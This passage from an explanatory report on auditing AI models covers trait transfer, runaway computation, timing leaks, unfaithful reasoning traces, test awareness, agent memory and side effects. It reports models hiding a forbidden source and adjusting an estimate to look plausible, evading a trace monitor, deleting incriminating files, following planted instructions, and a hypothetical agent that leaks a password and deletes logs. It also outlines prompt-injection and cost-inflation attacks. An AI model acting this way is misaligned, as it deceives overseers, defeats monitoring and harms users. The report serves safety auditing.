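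Hu and colleagues recovered that information with SALVE, a method that searches for the system prompt that makes the original model best at predicting the numbers, because in theory no other prompt should do better on average than the teacher's. They first trained a set of vectors to stand in for the prompt, then asked the model to put those vectors into words and kept the sentences that best predicted the data. SALVE named the right animal in 18 of 20 runs, while seven standard prompt-search methods never did. It worked even on data from which students had failed to learn the preference.

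Traits may sometimes transfer between models that don't share a starting model. The *Nature* version, *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*, allows for "behaviourally matched" base models instead of identical ones. Hu and colleagues also cite Draganov and colleagues (2026), who found that traits can pass between different models when the teacher's prompts cover a broad range of subjects. Most of the traits in these experiments are simple preferences, and Nature Asia reports that Cloud and colleagues call for more research on how complex traits might transfer.

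### What an auditor would need to know

An auditor who saw only ordinary outputs would probably pass both students that Lee and colleagues trained to match a teacher that lacked Korean ability. The distillation data would not distinguish the students, because both learned from the same text and teacher. The auditor would need to know that one began as a bilingual model, or train both further and observe the results.

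A trait passed on by subliminal learning can show up in the student's outputs, but only if the auditor asks about the right subject under the right conditions. An auditor who tested the wolf students without their usual system prompt would have seen little change. Cloud and colleagues are especially concerned about teachers that behave well during tests and badly elsewhere, since a student might inherit the same pattern. Auditors can't replace testing with reading the training data, because a list of numbers looks harmless whether or not the model that generated it had been told to love wolves. Even SALVE needs the weights of a suitable model as well as the data.

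In both cases, the missing information is about the model's history. The *Nature* paper suggests that safety evaluations may need to examine where models and their training data came from. For a distilled model, that means at least a record of the weights it started from, the model that produced its training data, and any instructions or fine-tuning that model had received. These records fall under outside-the-box access.

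## What if one model uses far more computation, or never stops?

Two models with almost the same test score can differ more than twentyfold in how much text they generate or energy they use, and one may fail to finish some runs. An auditor can find these differences without looking inside a model or knowing its history, but only by recording more than the answers. Much of the extra computation is merely wasteful, but extra computation becomes a safety problem when an attacker can trigger it, when an agent spends money that nobody is watching, or when the time a reply takes reveals another user's secrets.

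### What an answer costs

A language model runs its network once for every token it generates, including the tokens in its reasoning trace. The amount of computation behind an answer therefore depends mainly on how many tokens the model writes and how many weights it uses for each one. Running five attempts in parallel and keeping the most common answer takes about five times as much computation as one attempt.

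An agent's tool calls, such as web searches, also use computation, and each result adds to the text the model must read before its next step. If every step adds 1,000 tokens and the model rereads everything each time, it reads 55,000 tokens over ten steps and 5,050,000 over a hundred. Servers can avoid much of this rereading by storing the results of earlier computation.

On the physics problems in *PhySense* (2025), reasoning models wrote about 10,000 tokens per problem and other models about 1,000. Suppose models A and B each answer 80 of 100 questions correctly, but A writes 1,000 tokens per question and B writes 10,000. At 50 tokens a second, A takes 20 seconds per question and B takes 200. At $10 per million tokens, A costs one cent per question and B costs ten. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) measures efficiency as

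E = 1000 × (share of answers correct) / (average tokens per answer),

which gives 0.8 correct answers per thousand tokens for A and 0.08 for B. But if B's tokens cost a twentieth as much as A's, B is the cheaper model, at half a cent per question. A table of accuracy scores would show none of this.

### Measurements at similar accuracy

*OckBench* (Du, Kang and colleagues, 2025) tested models on 200 questions in mathematics, coding and science. DeepSeek-V4-Flash, at its highest effort setting, got 82.5% right with an average of 83,585 tokens per question. GPT-5.4, at medium effort, got 82.0% right with an average of 3,177. DeepSeek's output for the whole test still cost less, about $4.70 against $9.50, because its price per token was much lower. Token use also differed between two releases from the same company. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 84.5% with an average of 28,582 tokens, and Claude Opus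 4.7 scored 83.0% with 7,481. An ordinary test would probably show smaller gaps, because *OckBench* selected questions on which models' token counts varied most.

Energy use varies about as widely. *Measuring the Inference Energy Efficiency of Open-Weight LLMs* (Yang and Armour, 2026) reports how much electricity chips used to run 86 models on seven benchmarks. The main comparison covered 82 configurations, each a model with particular settings. For 61 of them, another configuration scored at least as high and used no more energy, and was strictly better on score or energy. Those 61 typically used about three to five times as much energy as the lowest-energy such alternative. In the most extreme case, Granite-4.2-30b with reasoning scored 77.6 and used 1,307 watt-hours, while Gemma-4-26B-A4B without reasoning scored 79.5 and used 49 watt-hours on the same hardware.

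Researchers often use token counts to compare costs. *LiveK12Bench* (2026) defends this on the grounds that each token takes one run of the network and is billed as one unit. But each run uses more energy in a large network than in a small one. Yang and Armour found that token counts gave the wrong energy ranking for 18% to 24% of pairs of configurations. They also found that one Gemma model used 23 times as much energy as another with a nearly equal token count.

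Tokens late in a long reply also took two to five times as much energy as early ones, partly because long replies fill the server's memory and leave room for fewer requests at once. In the example above, B might therefore use more than ten times as much energy as A even if the two models were the same size. On a server that handled only one request at a time, each token took 6.6 times as much energy on average as on a busy one. To compare two models' energy use, an auditor has to run them on the same hardware under the same load.

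Some differences in resource use are harmless. Storing weights in 8 bits instead of 16 cut energy use by about a quarter in Yang and Armour's tests and barely changed the scores. But to a customer, an unexplained drop in response time could be a sign that the company has quantised or replaced the model it advertises.

### When cost becomes a safety problem

Attackers can increase the cost of a request without changing its result. Tech Times' *AI Agents Can Be Tricked Into Burning Cash* (2026) describes an experiment in which attackers led agents into long chains of tool calls, raising the cost of a query by up to 658 times. The agents still completed their tasks, and filters that check prompts and outputs did not catch the attack. Enough such requests could make a service slow or unavailable for other users (denial of service), though the experiment is not evidence of a recorded attack on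 a company.

Researchers have also built models that reason far longer on certain inputs while still answering correctly. Comparing answers would not expose such a model, and measuring its average computation might not either. If 1 input in 1,000 takes 100 times as much computation as each of the others, the average rises by only about 10%.

Runaway spending has already happened without an attacker. *One null value, 15,000 API calls, a $50,000 bill* (Churchill, 2026) recounts a case from a report by Google Cloud and the security firm Mandiant. A financial company gave an agent access to its billing databases to reconcile accounts. The agent came across a corrupted empty value, and its tool for formatting the record failed. The agent kept retrying, making more than 15,000 paid calls in under an hour, which ran up a bill of about $50,000 and disrupted live transactions. In a smaller case, *This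 CEO caught his AI agent wasting $1,000 in tokens* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that the head of the software company Maxio lost $1,000 in one weekend.

Timing can reveal private content in AI services, as it can in compiled programs. After processing a prompt, a server may keep the result and reuse it for any later prompt that begins with the same words, so the later reply starts sooner. If different users share this stored work, an attacker can guess how someone else's prompt begins, send that guess, and time the response. A fast response suggests that the guess was right. The leak can occur even if the other user's reply is correct in every detail.

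In *Auditing Prompt Caching in Language Model APIs* (2025), Gu, Li and colleagues used timing to test commercial services and found that seven companies, including OpenAI, shared stored prompts across users. Timing also gave them evidence about the then-undisclosed design of one OpenAI model. *CacheSolidarity* (2026) explains how an attacker could extend a guess word by word to reconstruct a whole prompt. It also finds that the leak's strength depends on the length of the shared text, the model's size, the load and the hardware.

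Other leaks don't need a shared store. According to the survey *Beyond Data Privacy* (2025), response times and the sizes of data packets can reveal the topic of a private conversation. *Whisper Leak* (2025) describes a similar attack and thanks OpenAI, Mistral, Microsoft Azure, xAI and Meta for helping to address its findings. Researchers have therefore observed timing leaks in real services, though this is not evidence that criminals have used them.

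A system might also use computation for some purpose other than the answer. *Agents of Chaos* (2026) reports a case that was probably accidental. Someone other than the owner asked an agent called Ash to check for recently changed files until there were no more changes. Ash started two background scripts with no stopping condition and replied that the setup was complete. The scripts used resources for a task that should have been short, but nothing suggests a hidden goal. Auditors can use records of computation to estimate the most other work a system could have done, but they can't tell from those records what the work was for.

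### Right if it ever finishes

Computer scientists call a program partially correct if every answer it returns is right, and totally correct if it also always returns an answer. Suppose the task is to return n(n + 1)/2 for every whole number n, including negative ones. Of the four summing programs from the start, Formula is totally correct. Countdown is only partially correct, because it never returns a wrong answer but runs forever on −5. A program that runs forever on every input is partially correct for any task, since it never returns a wrong answer.

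Waiting can't show that a program will never stop. After an hour, an endless program looks just like a slow one. No general method of analysis can always decide the question either, as Alan Turing proved in 1936. This is called the halting problem, and the proof is short:

1. Suppose a procedure H can always tell whether a given program stops on a given input.
2. Write a program D that takes the text of any program and uses H to find out whether that program stops when given its own text. If H's answer is yes, D runs forever. If it is no, D stops.
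3. Give D its own text. D then stops exactly when H's answer is that it doesn't, so H is wrong about D.

As with Rice's theorem, people can still prove that particular programs stop. Engineers can also avoid the problem by imposing limits. An agent that can take at most 100 steps, each with a time limit, will stop whatever the model writes.

Developers sometimes leave these limits out. Hou, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Do Not Stop*, built a scanner that searches agents' source code for loops that could repeat a costly action with no effective limit, without trying to decide whether an agent will stop. The scanner flagged 74 such loops in 6,549 projects, and manual review confirmed 68 of them, in 47 projects. In one project, the code calls a model, adds to the conversation whenever the model requests a web search, and calls the model again. Only the model's output can end this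 loop, so the agent might stop after two rounds or after thousands. Less than 1% of the projects had a confirmed flaw, but the study covers only flaws visible in the code, and the scanner may have missed some of those.

### How a language model stops

A language model's vocabulary includes an end token, and the reply ends when the sampling rule picks it. The software can also stop the reply at a maximum length. For agents, an outside controller may set limits on time, steps or spending, and a person may intervene. Many reasoning models use another marker to end the reasoning trace and begin the answer.

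The sampling rule can determine whether a reply ever ends. Suppose the end token has a 2% probability at every step while some other token is always more likely. A model that samples tokens according to their probabilities will stop after 50 tokens on average. If it always picks the most likely token instead, it will never stop on its own.

Some models are usable only with an outside limit on their reasoning. *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) reports on small Qwen reasoning models that, on some prompts, never wrote the marker that ends the reasoning. Without a limit, they scored close to zero because they kept reasoning until they ran out of space, so the evaluators forced them to start answering after 32,000 tokens. *Constructing Pareto Frontiers of Optimal Reasoning Termination Methods for Overthinking* (2026) describes two other controls: deciding in advance whether a question needs reasoning,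 and monitoring the trace to decide when to stop. An auditor who tests a model with such controls learns how the whole system stops, but the same weights may behave differently in other software.

### What a time limit hides

When a time or length limit cuts off an endless run, it looks like an ordinary failure because the user sees only an empty reply, an error or half an answer. *Output Discipline Sets the Floor* (2026) gives an example from medical cases. One model's answers were typically about 100 characters long, but in 36.5% of one set of runs and 47.5% of another, it used its entire allowance of 8,192 tokens and returned nothing. Marking these runs as wrong would suggest that the model lacked medical knowledge, even though it never gave an answer.

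An incomplete reply doesn't show what went wrong, either. In one experiment in *Reasoning-Trace Collapse* (2026), 41.8% of Olmo-3-7B's replies broke off before the reasoning ended, and nearly all of those had reached the length limit. In another, 55.1% broke off, nearly all because the model produced an end token in the middle of its reasoning. A longer limit might help in the first experiment but would do almost nothing in the second.

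Evaluators who drop unfinished runs can make a model look much better than it is. Suppose model A finishes all 100 questions and gets 80 right, while model B finishes 70 and gets 63 right. If unfinished runs count as wrong, A scores 80% and B scores 63%. If the evaluator drops them, B scores 63 out of 70, or 90%, and appears better than A. B's score with unlimited time could be anywhere from 63% to 93%.

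Dropping unfinished runs is fair only if the model would have got those questions right as often as the ones it finished. That is unlikely, because models tend to run longest on the hardest questions. Yang and Armour report scores calculated this way only as an optimistic upper bound. In four Qwen configurations, 25% to 62% of requests reached the length limit, and dropping them would raise the overall scores to between 78 and 88.

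Counting every unfinished run as wrong can be unfair to a slow model that would eventually have succeeded. Yang and Armour raised the token limit for four models from about 32,000 to as many as 128,000. Scores on AIME 2026, a mathematics competition, rose by 7 to 25 points, while energy use grew by up to six times. DeepSeek-V4-Flash went from last of the four to first, so a ranking is hard to interpret without knowing the token limit.

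Measures of computation can have a similar bias. Du and colleagues count runs that end in an error as wrong but leave them out of the average token count. If an evaluator using this rule treats timeouts as errors, the average will omit some of the runs that used the most tokens.

### Why reasoning models loop

Reasoning models sometimes repeat the same text until they reach a limit. *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?* (Pipis, Garg and colleagues, 2025) tested models on problems from earlier AIME competitions and counted a reply as looping if some run of 30 tokens appeared in it at least 20 times. At low temperature, the smallest distilled Qwen model, with 1.5 billion parameters, looped in 76% of replies, and the 32-billion-parameter model in 37%. OpenThinker3-1.5B looped in 30% of replies and its teacher in only 4%, so a distilled student can also differ from its teacher in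 how often it loops. Harder problems also caused more loops. At temperature zero, the same student looped on 51% of hard problems and 13% of easy ones.

Pipis and colleagues argue that loops come from imperfect learning. Suppose a teacher at a difficult step makes progress 70% of the time and restates a known fact the other 30%. A student that can't tell the right next step from four plausible alternatives spreads the 70% across all five, giving each 14%. Restating the fact keeps its 30% and is now the most likely choice. At a temperature of zero, the student restates the fact, faces nearly the same choice, and restates it again, and each repetition also makes another more likely.

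The researchers reproduced this effect in small networks trained to find paths through a diagram. They also gave the teacher one student's text from just before it began to loop, and the teacher continued without looping. Adding randomness by raising the temperature helped students escape loops, but their replies remained longer than the teacher's, so it did not make up for what they had failed to learn.

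Duan, Pang and colleagues (2026), in *Circular Reasoning*, wrote 700 tasks to provoke loops, such as long divisions and logical paradoxes. Open reasoning models looped on 15% to 62% of them, and models available through companies' services looped on 5% to 23%. No model looped on more than 10% of the AIME 2025 problems. The models date from 2025 or earlier, so these rates may not apply to current ones.

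Researchers disagree about whether larger models loop less. Pipis and colleagues found that they do, as did *When Does In-Context Search Help?* (2026), but Duan and colleagues found no significant link between size and looping. The studies used different tasks and sampling settings, and the effect may depend on the model family. In Duan and colleagues' results, the looping rate for distilled Qwen models falls from 62% at 7 billion parameters to 50% at 32 billion, but the rate for Qwen3 models stays near 30% at every size.

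White-box access can help catch loops early. In the two models that Duan and colleagues studied closely, simple classifiers detected looping from the activations with at least 99% accuracy. In loops made of repeated statements, the activations began to cycle before the text visibly repeated.

A check for repeated text will miss some endless runs. *When Can One Neuron Fix Repetition Loops in LLMs?* (2026) separately categorizes runs in which the model is still correcting itself in new words when it reaches the limit. In *Output Discipline Sets the Floor*, none of the 14 unfinished texts that the researchers could classify triggered the repetition detector.

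Developers can reduce looping through training. *Jais 3* (2026), a paper on Arabic language models, reports removing 305 records of agents stuck in tool-call loops from its web-search data. Liquid AI's *LFM2.5-1.2B-Thinking* reports that loops fell from 15.74% of replies to 0.36% after training that treated looping replies as bad examples and penalised repetition. On a larger model, Liquid AI cut the rate on hard mathematics and coding prompts from 10.2% to 1.4%.

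### Agents that continue after the task is done

An agent can complete its task and still fail to stop. *Done, But Not Sure* (2026) tested models that had to act in an environment and then report that they had finished. InternVL3.5-38B reached the goal in 399 episodes but never reported success in 201 of them, and mostly kept moving. Gemini-3.1-Pro failed to report success in only four episodes. An evaluator that checks only whether the agent reached the goal would count all of these episodes as successes.

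Similar failures occur in office software. *Are We There Yet?* (2026) studied agents that operate desktop programs for blind users. Among 2,148 attempts that the agents only partly completed, 19.1% involved a failure to stop at the right time, including stopping too early. In one attempt, the agent added the spreadsheet page it was asked for and then kept adding more.

Failing to finish is different from resisting a request to stop. A length limit will stop a model caught in a loop, and the model may never have received a stop request, because it usually can't read new messages while writing a reply. A system resists only if it receives the request and then carries on or interferes with the means of stopping it. To test for resistance, an auditor has to send a stop request, confirm that the agent received it, and record what the agent does next. The auditor should also check for anything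 the agent left running, because background scripts like Ash's can continue after the agent stops.

It is also easy to misjudge why a system keeps running. *Agents of Chaos* describes agents that seemed to be stuck in an endless conversation, which led their owner to shut one of them down in a panic. It later emerged that a user had been prompting the agents every few messages.

### What to record

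For every run, an auditor should record:

- the number of tokens, including those in the reasoning trace;
- the time to the first token and the total time;
- the energy used, where the auditor can measure it, with the hardware and load;
- the number and cost of tool calls and parallel attempts;
- the limits in force, and whether the run ended with an end token, a limit, an error or an outside decision.

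*Energy Use of AI Inference, Efficiency Pathways, and Test-Time Scaling* (2025) warns that averages can mislead because a few long outputs may account for much of the energy. An audit report should therefore give the median, the highest 1% and the worst case for each measure. The worst case observed still depends on the number of runs, and even thousands of random tests can miss a rare endless loop, just as they can miss a rare disagreement.

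These figures should include unfinished runs. If the software stopped a run at 32,000 tokens, the record should list its length as "at least 32,000", since nobody knows how long the run would have continued. The report should also give the number of unfinished runs beside the accuracy score, so readers can work out the score with those runs counted as wrong.

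## What can a model's reasoning and memory contain that its answer does not?

A model can give an ordinary answer after relying on a hint it never mentions, writing out someone's medical details in its reasoning, or storing a note that changes what it does next week. An auditor can look for such differences in the reasoning trace, the activations, and any stored memory. The trace is text that anyone with access can read. The activations require special tools to interpret, and servers normally discard them soon after the reply. Some assistants keep notes, memory files or cached data between sessions. None of these fully records how the model reached its answer. Traces leave things out, a pattern in the activations may not affect the answer, and an assistant may never read a note it has stored.

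### Do traces mention what influenced the answer?

Some traces reveal important facts that the answer omits. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, describes an example in its April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview, a report on the company's tests of the model. An early version of the model was told not to read certain database records, which contained the answer to its task, but it accidentally retrieved the answer through an overly broad search. The model submitted that figure without disclosing its source. It also widened the margin of error, after writing in its trace that the interval should look "tight but not implausibly tight". Someone who saw only the figure and the margin could have taken them for an honest estimate.

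Other traces omit what determined the answer. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, a 2025 Anthropic study, Chen and colleagues measured how often this happens by giving models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint that pointed to a particular option. If a model switched to the hinted option, they checked whether its trace mentioned the hint. Young (2026) reports in *Lie to Me* that Claude 3.7 Sonnet's traces did so 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1's 39%. Traces that left out the hint tended to be longer than traces that mentioned it, so a long trace is no sign of a complete one. Chen and colleagues also found that reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results, could make models exploit hints more often, yet fewer than 2% of the traces mentioned this.

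Young ran a similar experiment on 12 models with published weights, using 498 questions. Each hint pointed to a randomly chosen wrong option. One hint attributed the option to a Stanford professor, and another to the model itself in an earlier conversation. Others presented it as the answer in the question's metadata, in an automated grader's key or in a stolen answer key. In nearly 30,000 runs with a written hint, the models switched to the hinted option 10,276 times, and 69.7% of the traces from those cases included an acknowledgment of the hint. The rate ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and model size explained almost none of the variation. It was 79.4% for the stolen key but only 35.5% for the supposed earlier answer.

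These rates depend heavily on how acknowledgement is judged. Young's main judge was a language model that decided whether the reasoning depended on the hint. A second method, which began by searching for phrases such as "professor believes", raised the overall rate to 82.6% and the rate for the professor's opinion from 53.9% to 97.3%. Many traces apparently mentioned the professor without treating the opinion as a reason for the answer. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8% with the main judge, nearly twice the 2025 figure. Young attributes the gap to more explicit hints, possible updates to the model and a broader definition of acknowledgement, so the higher score doesn't show that traces have become more faithful. Some switches may also have happened by chance, in which case there was no influence from the hint to report.

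A keyword search found the hint in about 87.5% of traces but only 28.6% of final answers. For GPT-OSS-120B, it found the hint in 93.0% of traces and none of the final answers.

*Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) finds unfaithful traces even without artificially planted hints. One sign is that a model gives the same answer to opposite questions, with a different argument each time. For example, it might answer "yes" both when asked whether river A is longer than river B and when asked whether B is longer than A. Each argument may look reasonable, but a tendency to answer "yes" would explain the two answers better than either argument does. Reasoning models' traces were generally more faithful than other models' in this study, but not entirely faithful.

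### Can an incomplete trace still be useful?

A trace can help someone predict a model's behaviour even if it leaves things out. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) tested this by asking other models to predict a model's answers, with and without seeing its explanations. The explanations helped for every model tested. For the best-performing models, they corrected about a third of the wrong predictions, which would, for example, raise a predictor's accuracy from 70% to about 80%. The conclusion also held when reasoning traces replaced the explanations written for users.

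Traces are useful for safety monitoring if a monitor catches more misbehaviour when it can read them. Davies and Bearman (2026), in *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, recommend that developers report how well monitors do with actions alone, with traces alone, and with both. For example, if a monitor catches 60 of 100 planted sabotage attempts from the actions and 85 when it also sees the traces, the traces add 25 catches, even if they are incomplete. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) explains that traces matter most when misbehaviour is hard to recognise from actions. A monitor can often recognise a highly destructive action without a trace, but if a model does badly on a test, its actions may not show whether it failed on purpose.

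An unfaithful trace can still mislead a monitor, and no single test catches every kind of unfaithfulness. Davies and Bearman recommend planting hints to detect justifications that a model writes after its answer is settled. To test whether the model needs the written steps, researchers can alter or remove some of them and see whether performance falls. They can also reword the trace without changing its apparent meaning. If performance then falls, the original wording carried information that a human reader would not notice.

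Auditors need to repeat these tests for each new model. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra's traces are substantially less useful for monitoring than those of earlier models. Astra can do many more tasks without writing a trace, so a monitor can see only its actions in those cases. In one test, Astra shortened its traces disproportionately once it was told about a monitor that read them, and it occasionally escaped detection. OpenAI found no sign that Astra could hide useful reasoning inside unrelated text. Most of the evidence comes from tests in which researchers told the model to evade monitoring, so it shows what Astra can do more than what it tends to do.

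Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 reports that the model is among the most capable Anthropic has tested at controlling what appears in its own reasoning, and treats this as weak evidence that the model may be harder to monitor. According to Davies and Bearman, Google DeepMind found Gemini 4 Argon harder to monitor than its past models, although Argon's reasoning traces remained readable and informative.

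### Private data in the trace

A revealing trace can itself do harm by exposing private data. In *Leaky Thoughts*, Green, Gubri and colleagues (2025) gave models invented user profiles, each with 26 details such as age and health conditions. They then asked the models whether to share a particular detail in a given situation, such as booking a restaurant table. They told the models to use placeholders instead of the actual details in their traces. Seven of the eight reasoning models used placeholders in about 1% of traces or fewer, and DeepSeek-R1 used them in about 5%. Between 19% and 78% of traces contained private data from the profiles, depending on the model.

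Green and colleagues lengthened the reasoning traces of three models from 175 tokens to 1,050. The share of answers that withheld details that were inappropriate to share rose by about 10 percentage points on average, but the share of traces containing private data also rose, by about 12. An evaluator who read only the answers would have seen privacy improve and missed the increase in private data in the traces.

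The trace can also end up in the answer. In one case, DeepSeek-R1 correctly refused to give a user's age, then resumed reasoning in the visible part of its reply and stated that the user was 41. An attacker can extract a trace with a prompt injection, which is text written to override the model's instructions. When Green and colleagues removed private details from the traces, the agents became less useful.

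*Red-Teaming a Sovereign LLM, Its Reasoning and Its Training Stages* (2026) found the same problem with confidential records about third parties. In all four model families with a reasoning mode, some replies leaked protected information only in the trace, ranging from 3% to 49% of complete replies. Switching on reasoning in Qwen3 8B cut the share of final answers with leaks from 55% to 42%, but another 23% of replies leaked only in the trace, bringing the total to 65%. Telling models not to repeat personal data in their reasoning made no significant difference. Most models reasoned in English and sometimes translated German, French or Italian records, so a filter that searched for the original wording could miss the leak.

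### How Claude adds 36 and 59

Activations can show that a model's own account of its method is wrong. In 2025, Anthropic researchers studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds two-digit numbers. When asked how it had added 36 and 59, the model described the method taught in school, in which you add 6 and 9 to get 15, write down the 5, carry the 1, and then add 3, 5 and 1 to get 9, which gives 95.

The activations showed two processes running in parallel:

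1. One estimated the size of the answer from rough values of the two numbers, and arrived at about 92.
2. The other used only the last digits. It drew on the memorised fact that a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 gives a number ending in 5.
3. The model combined the two results. Of the numbers that end in 5, the closest to 92 is 95.

The estimate can be rough, since any number from 91 to 99 is closer to 95 than to the neighbouring candidates, 85 and 105. A correct answer is consistent with both methods, and even a mistake might not show which one a model used. A model could answer 85 because it forgot to carry the 1 or because its estimate was too low.

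The model gives its description after it answers, unlike a reasoning trace, which it writes before the answer. The researchers suggest that Claude learned to explain arithmetic by imitating people's written explanations, but had to learn to do the sums directly. An auditor who asks a model how it works may therefore get a good description of how people do the task.

Other models use related methods. Kantamneni and Tegmark, in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, found that three mid-sized language models represent numbers along a generalised helix, or spiral. They propose that the models add with a version of the Clock method, which researchers had earlier found in small networks for modular addition. A number's position along the length of the spiral can record its size, and its position around each turn can record its remainder. This resembles Claude's separation of size and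 last digit.

### Does the model use what a researcher can read?

A researcher may be able to read information from a model's activations even if it has no effect on the answer. *A Geometric Calculator*, from Goodfire, a company that studies the internals of AI models, makes this distinction for a model that answers questions about months by adding numbers. To add 6 and 8, the model represents the numbers on several circles at once. On a circle with ten positions, the sum lands on 4, the last digit of 14. On a circle with five positions, 6 becomes 1 and 8 becomes 3, so the sum again lands on 4, the remainder when 14 is divided by 5. These matches are only correlational, so Goodfire also strengthened the signal on all the circles to test whether this affected the model's answer.

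Changing a signal gives better evidence than reading it, but it can also mislead. A large enough change to the activations may disrupt the model regardless of what they represent. Researchers therefore compare the change with changes of the same size in random directions. They also check whether the model's behaviour varies with the signal when they don't intervene. Both checks are important when the signal bears on safety, for example when it represents whether the model is being tested.

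### Signs that a model is being tested

A model that behaves well only when it recognises a test could pass every safety evaluation. Anthropic's 2025 *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* describes an attempt to measure this with 100 invented scenarios that tempted the model to do something harmful, such as deleting evidence of its own misconduct. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did nothing harmful in any of them, but it mentioned in more than 80% of its responses that the scenario might be a test.

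The researchers wanted to know how the model would act if its internal signs of a test were weaker. They looked for directions in its activations related to testing, much as He and colleagues later did for refusal. They found one by comparing a description of an AI being tested with one of an AI talking to a user. They then suppressed this direction while the model responded to the scenarios, and repeated the experiment with the other directions.

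All of these directions made the model mention tests less often. With the most effective ones, it took harmful actions in 8% or 9% of the scenarios. Most of the others left the rate at zero or raised it to 1% to 5%, where 1% is a single scenario. Ten random directions produced no harmful actions, so disruption alone probably doesn't explain the increase. Claude Sonnet 4, the previous model, took harmful actions in about 11% of the scenarios with no suppression.

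In one scenario, the model found that it could delete incriminating files without leaving a record. It normally refused and did not mention a test. When researchers suppressed one of the directions, it deleted the files. This suggests that an unstated internal representation of being tested may have contributed to the refusal, although the suppression may also have damaged the model's reasoning.

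Suppression raised harmful actions from zero to one or a few in 50 scenarios about sabotaging research, but the rate stayed at zero in scenarios about financial crime. The researchers also examined 1,000 responses that an earlier version of the model produced without any intervention. Among those that didn't mention a test, the signals predicted harmful behaviour better than chance, but only weakly. Anthropic adds that the model need not be deceiving its testers on purpose, since a scenario that looks like a test might simply remind it of its ethical principles.

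For Claude Mythos Preview in 2026, Anthropic also used a trained model that turns activations into short descriptions in ordinary language. Researchers removed scenarios that openly mentioned testing, then searched the descriptions for signs that Mythos Preview recognized a test, such as a mention of a simulated safety evaluation. Of its remaining turns in automated audits, 7.6% showed such signs, mostly of unspoken recognition, and another 9.4% were ambiguous. In Anthropic's own everyday use of the model for coding, the rate was roughly 0.3% (seven of about 2,700 turns). The everyday tasks were usually less dramatic than the audits, and Anthropic notes that the rate could be higher in real situations with high stakes. A second detection method was noisy and agreed only weakly with the first.

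Suppressing these signs in an early version of Mythos Preview moderately increased misbehaviour in the audits. The largest increase was in cooperation with people who wanted to misuse the model, while effects on deception, power-seeking and self-preservation were limited. Even then, the model misbehaved less than Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 did without suppression.

OpenAI had GPT-6 Astra and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, respond to 54,218 coding tasks from its own staff's past work, with another model simulating the tools. Astra received 34 flags for serious misbehaviour, 53% fewer than Sol's 73. But Astra's traces more often showed awareness of being evaluated, in 9.6% of runs compared with 2.8% for Sol. When OpenAI left out every task on which either model's trace showed such awareness, Astra still received about 57% fewer serious flags than Sol. Awareness shown in the traces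 therefore doesn't explain the improvement, but this check can't rule out awareness that the traces don't show.

Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, ran Astra through its own scenarios and found signs of test awareness in up to 50.6% of the traces. It concluded that Astra's low rates of misbehaviour in those scenarios were not substantial evidence for or against the model's alignment.

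### What an assistant keeps for tomorrow

Two assistants with the same weights can give the same reply today and behave differently tomorrow because they stored different things. Suppose a user asks assistants A and B to summarise a supplier's web page. The page lists a new bank account for payments, but both assistants give the same short summary, which doesn't mention the account. A stores nothing, while B saves the account number in its notes. The next day, the user asks each assistant to pay the supplier's invoice. A asks which account to use, and B sends the money to the new one. If a criminal had altered the page, B would have paid the criminal because of a note it saved in an earlier session. A record of only the second day's conversation wouldn't show where B got the account number.

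An assistant with memory takes in more than the user's message. On day t, it works as

(reply_t, memory_{t+1}) = F(message_t, memory_t).

An auditor who compares replies on one day checks only the first of the two results. *Logger*, the summing program that saves a copy of its input, never reads that copy, so the copy can't affect its later answers. If *Logger* did read the copy, the copy would become part of its input.

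Notes and saved pages can change a model's answers, because the software may put them into the model's prompt in a later session. Servers also reuse stored prompts to save time, but this should not change the answers.

Testing over several days helps, but it doesn't scale well. Edward Moore proved in 1956 that if two deterministic machines with n internal states each can ever give different outputs, some sequence of at most 2n − 1 inputs will reveal the difference. A memory with just 20 yes-or-no entries has more than a million possible states, so Moore's limit is about two million messages, and the auditor would have to find the right sequence. A test that clears the memory before each question only observes how the model behaves on the first day.

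Reading what an assistant has stored is usually easier, but it requires access to the software around the model. An auditor can also swap the two assistants' memories. If A now pays the new account and B asks which account to use, the stored note explains the difference. This applies the idea of an interchange intervention to files instead of activations. If the swap changes nothing, the note may be harmless, or the software may load it only when a later message concerns a related subject.

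OpenAI tested how GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra respond to stored content that someone else planted. It gave the agent a browsing task without an internet connection. The browser's local cache held a simulated message board with instructions such as disclosing private information or approving improper access. Both models found the board in at least 97.5% of runs. GPT-5.6 Sol engaged with it in 84% of runs and followed the instructions in 52%, while GPT-6 Astra engaged with it in 27% and never followed them. Because the content was already there when the agent started, the test doesn't show what either model would choose to store for a later session.

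## What can an agent change while returning the right result?

An agent can return the result it was asked for and also delete files, expose private data or send messages to strangers. Checking the result will not reveal any of this. An auditor can find some of it by comparing the agent's environment before and after the run, but finding the rest requires a record of what the agent did.

### Answer, trajectory and environment

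The final answer is what the agent returns when it finishes, such as a corrected program or a message that a refund has gone through. The trajectory is the full record of the messages the agent wrote, the tools it called and the results it received. The state of the environment is the condition of everything outside the model that the agent's actions can change, including files, databases, user accounts and other people's servers.

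A side effect is a change to the environment that is not part of the returned answer. *Logger*, the summing program that saves its input to a file, has one side effect, which is easy to separate from the sum. This is harder with agents because their task is often to change something. An agent that books a flight has to alter the airline's database, so a checker must distinguish the change the customer wanted from any others.

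*Beyond Task Completion* (Cao, Driouich and Thomas, 2026) divides an agent's actions into reads, writes and communications. In the paper's model, only writes change the environment. On the open internet this division is less clear, because a request to read a web page also sends data to whoever runs the site.

### Two agents fix the same bug

Suppose a booking program rejects the date 29 February, and a company asks agents A and B to fix it. Both make the same one-line fix, which is all A does, and both versions pass all 40 of the project's tests.

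B can't open a settings file that contains the database password, so it makes the file readable by every account on the machine. It then pastes the settings and an error message into an outside debugging website. It turns off the login check for two minutes while it tests the repaired page, then turns it back on. Finally, it deletes the program's log, which has grown large.

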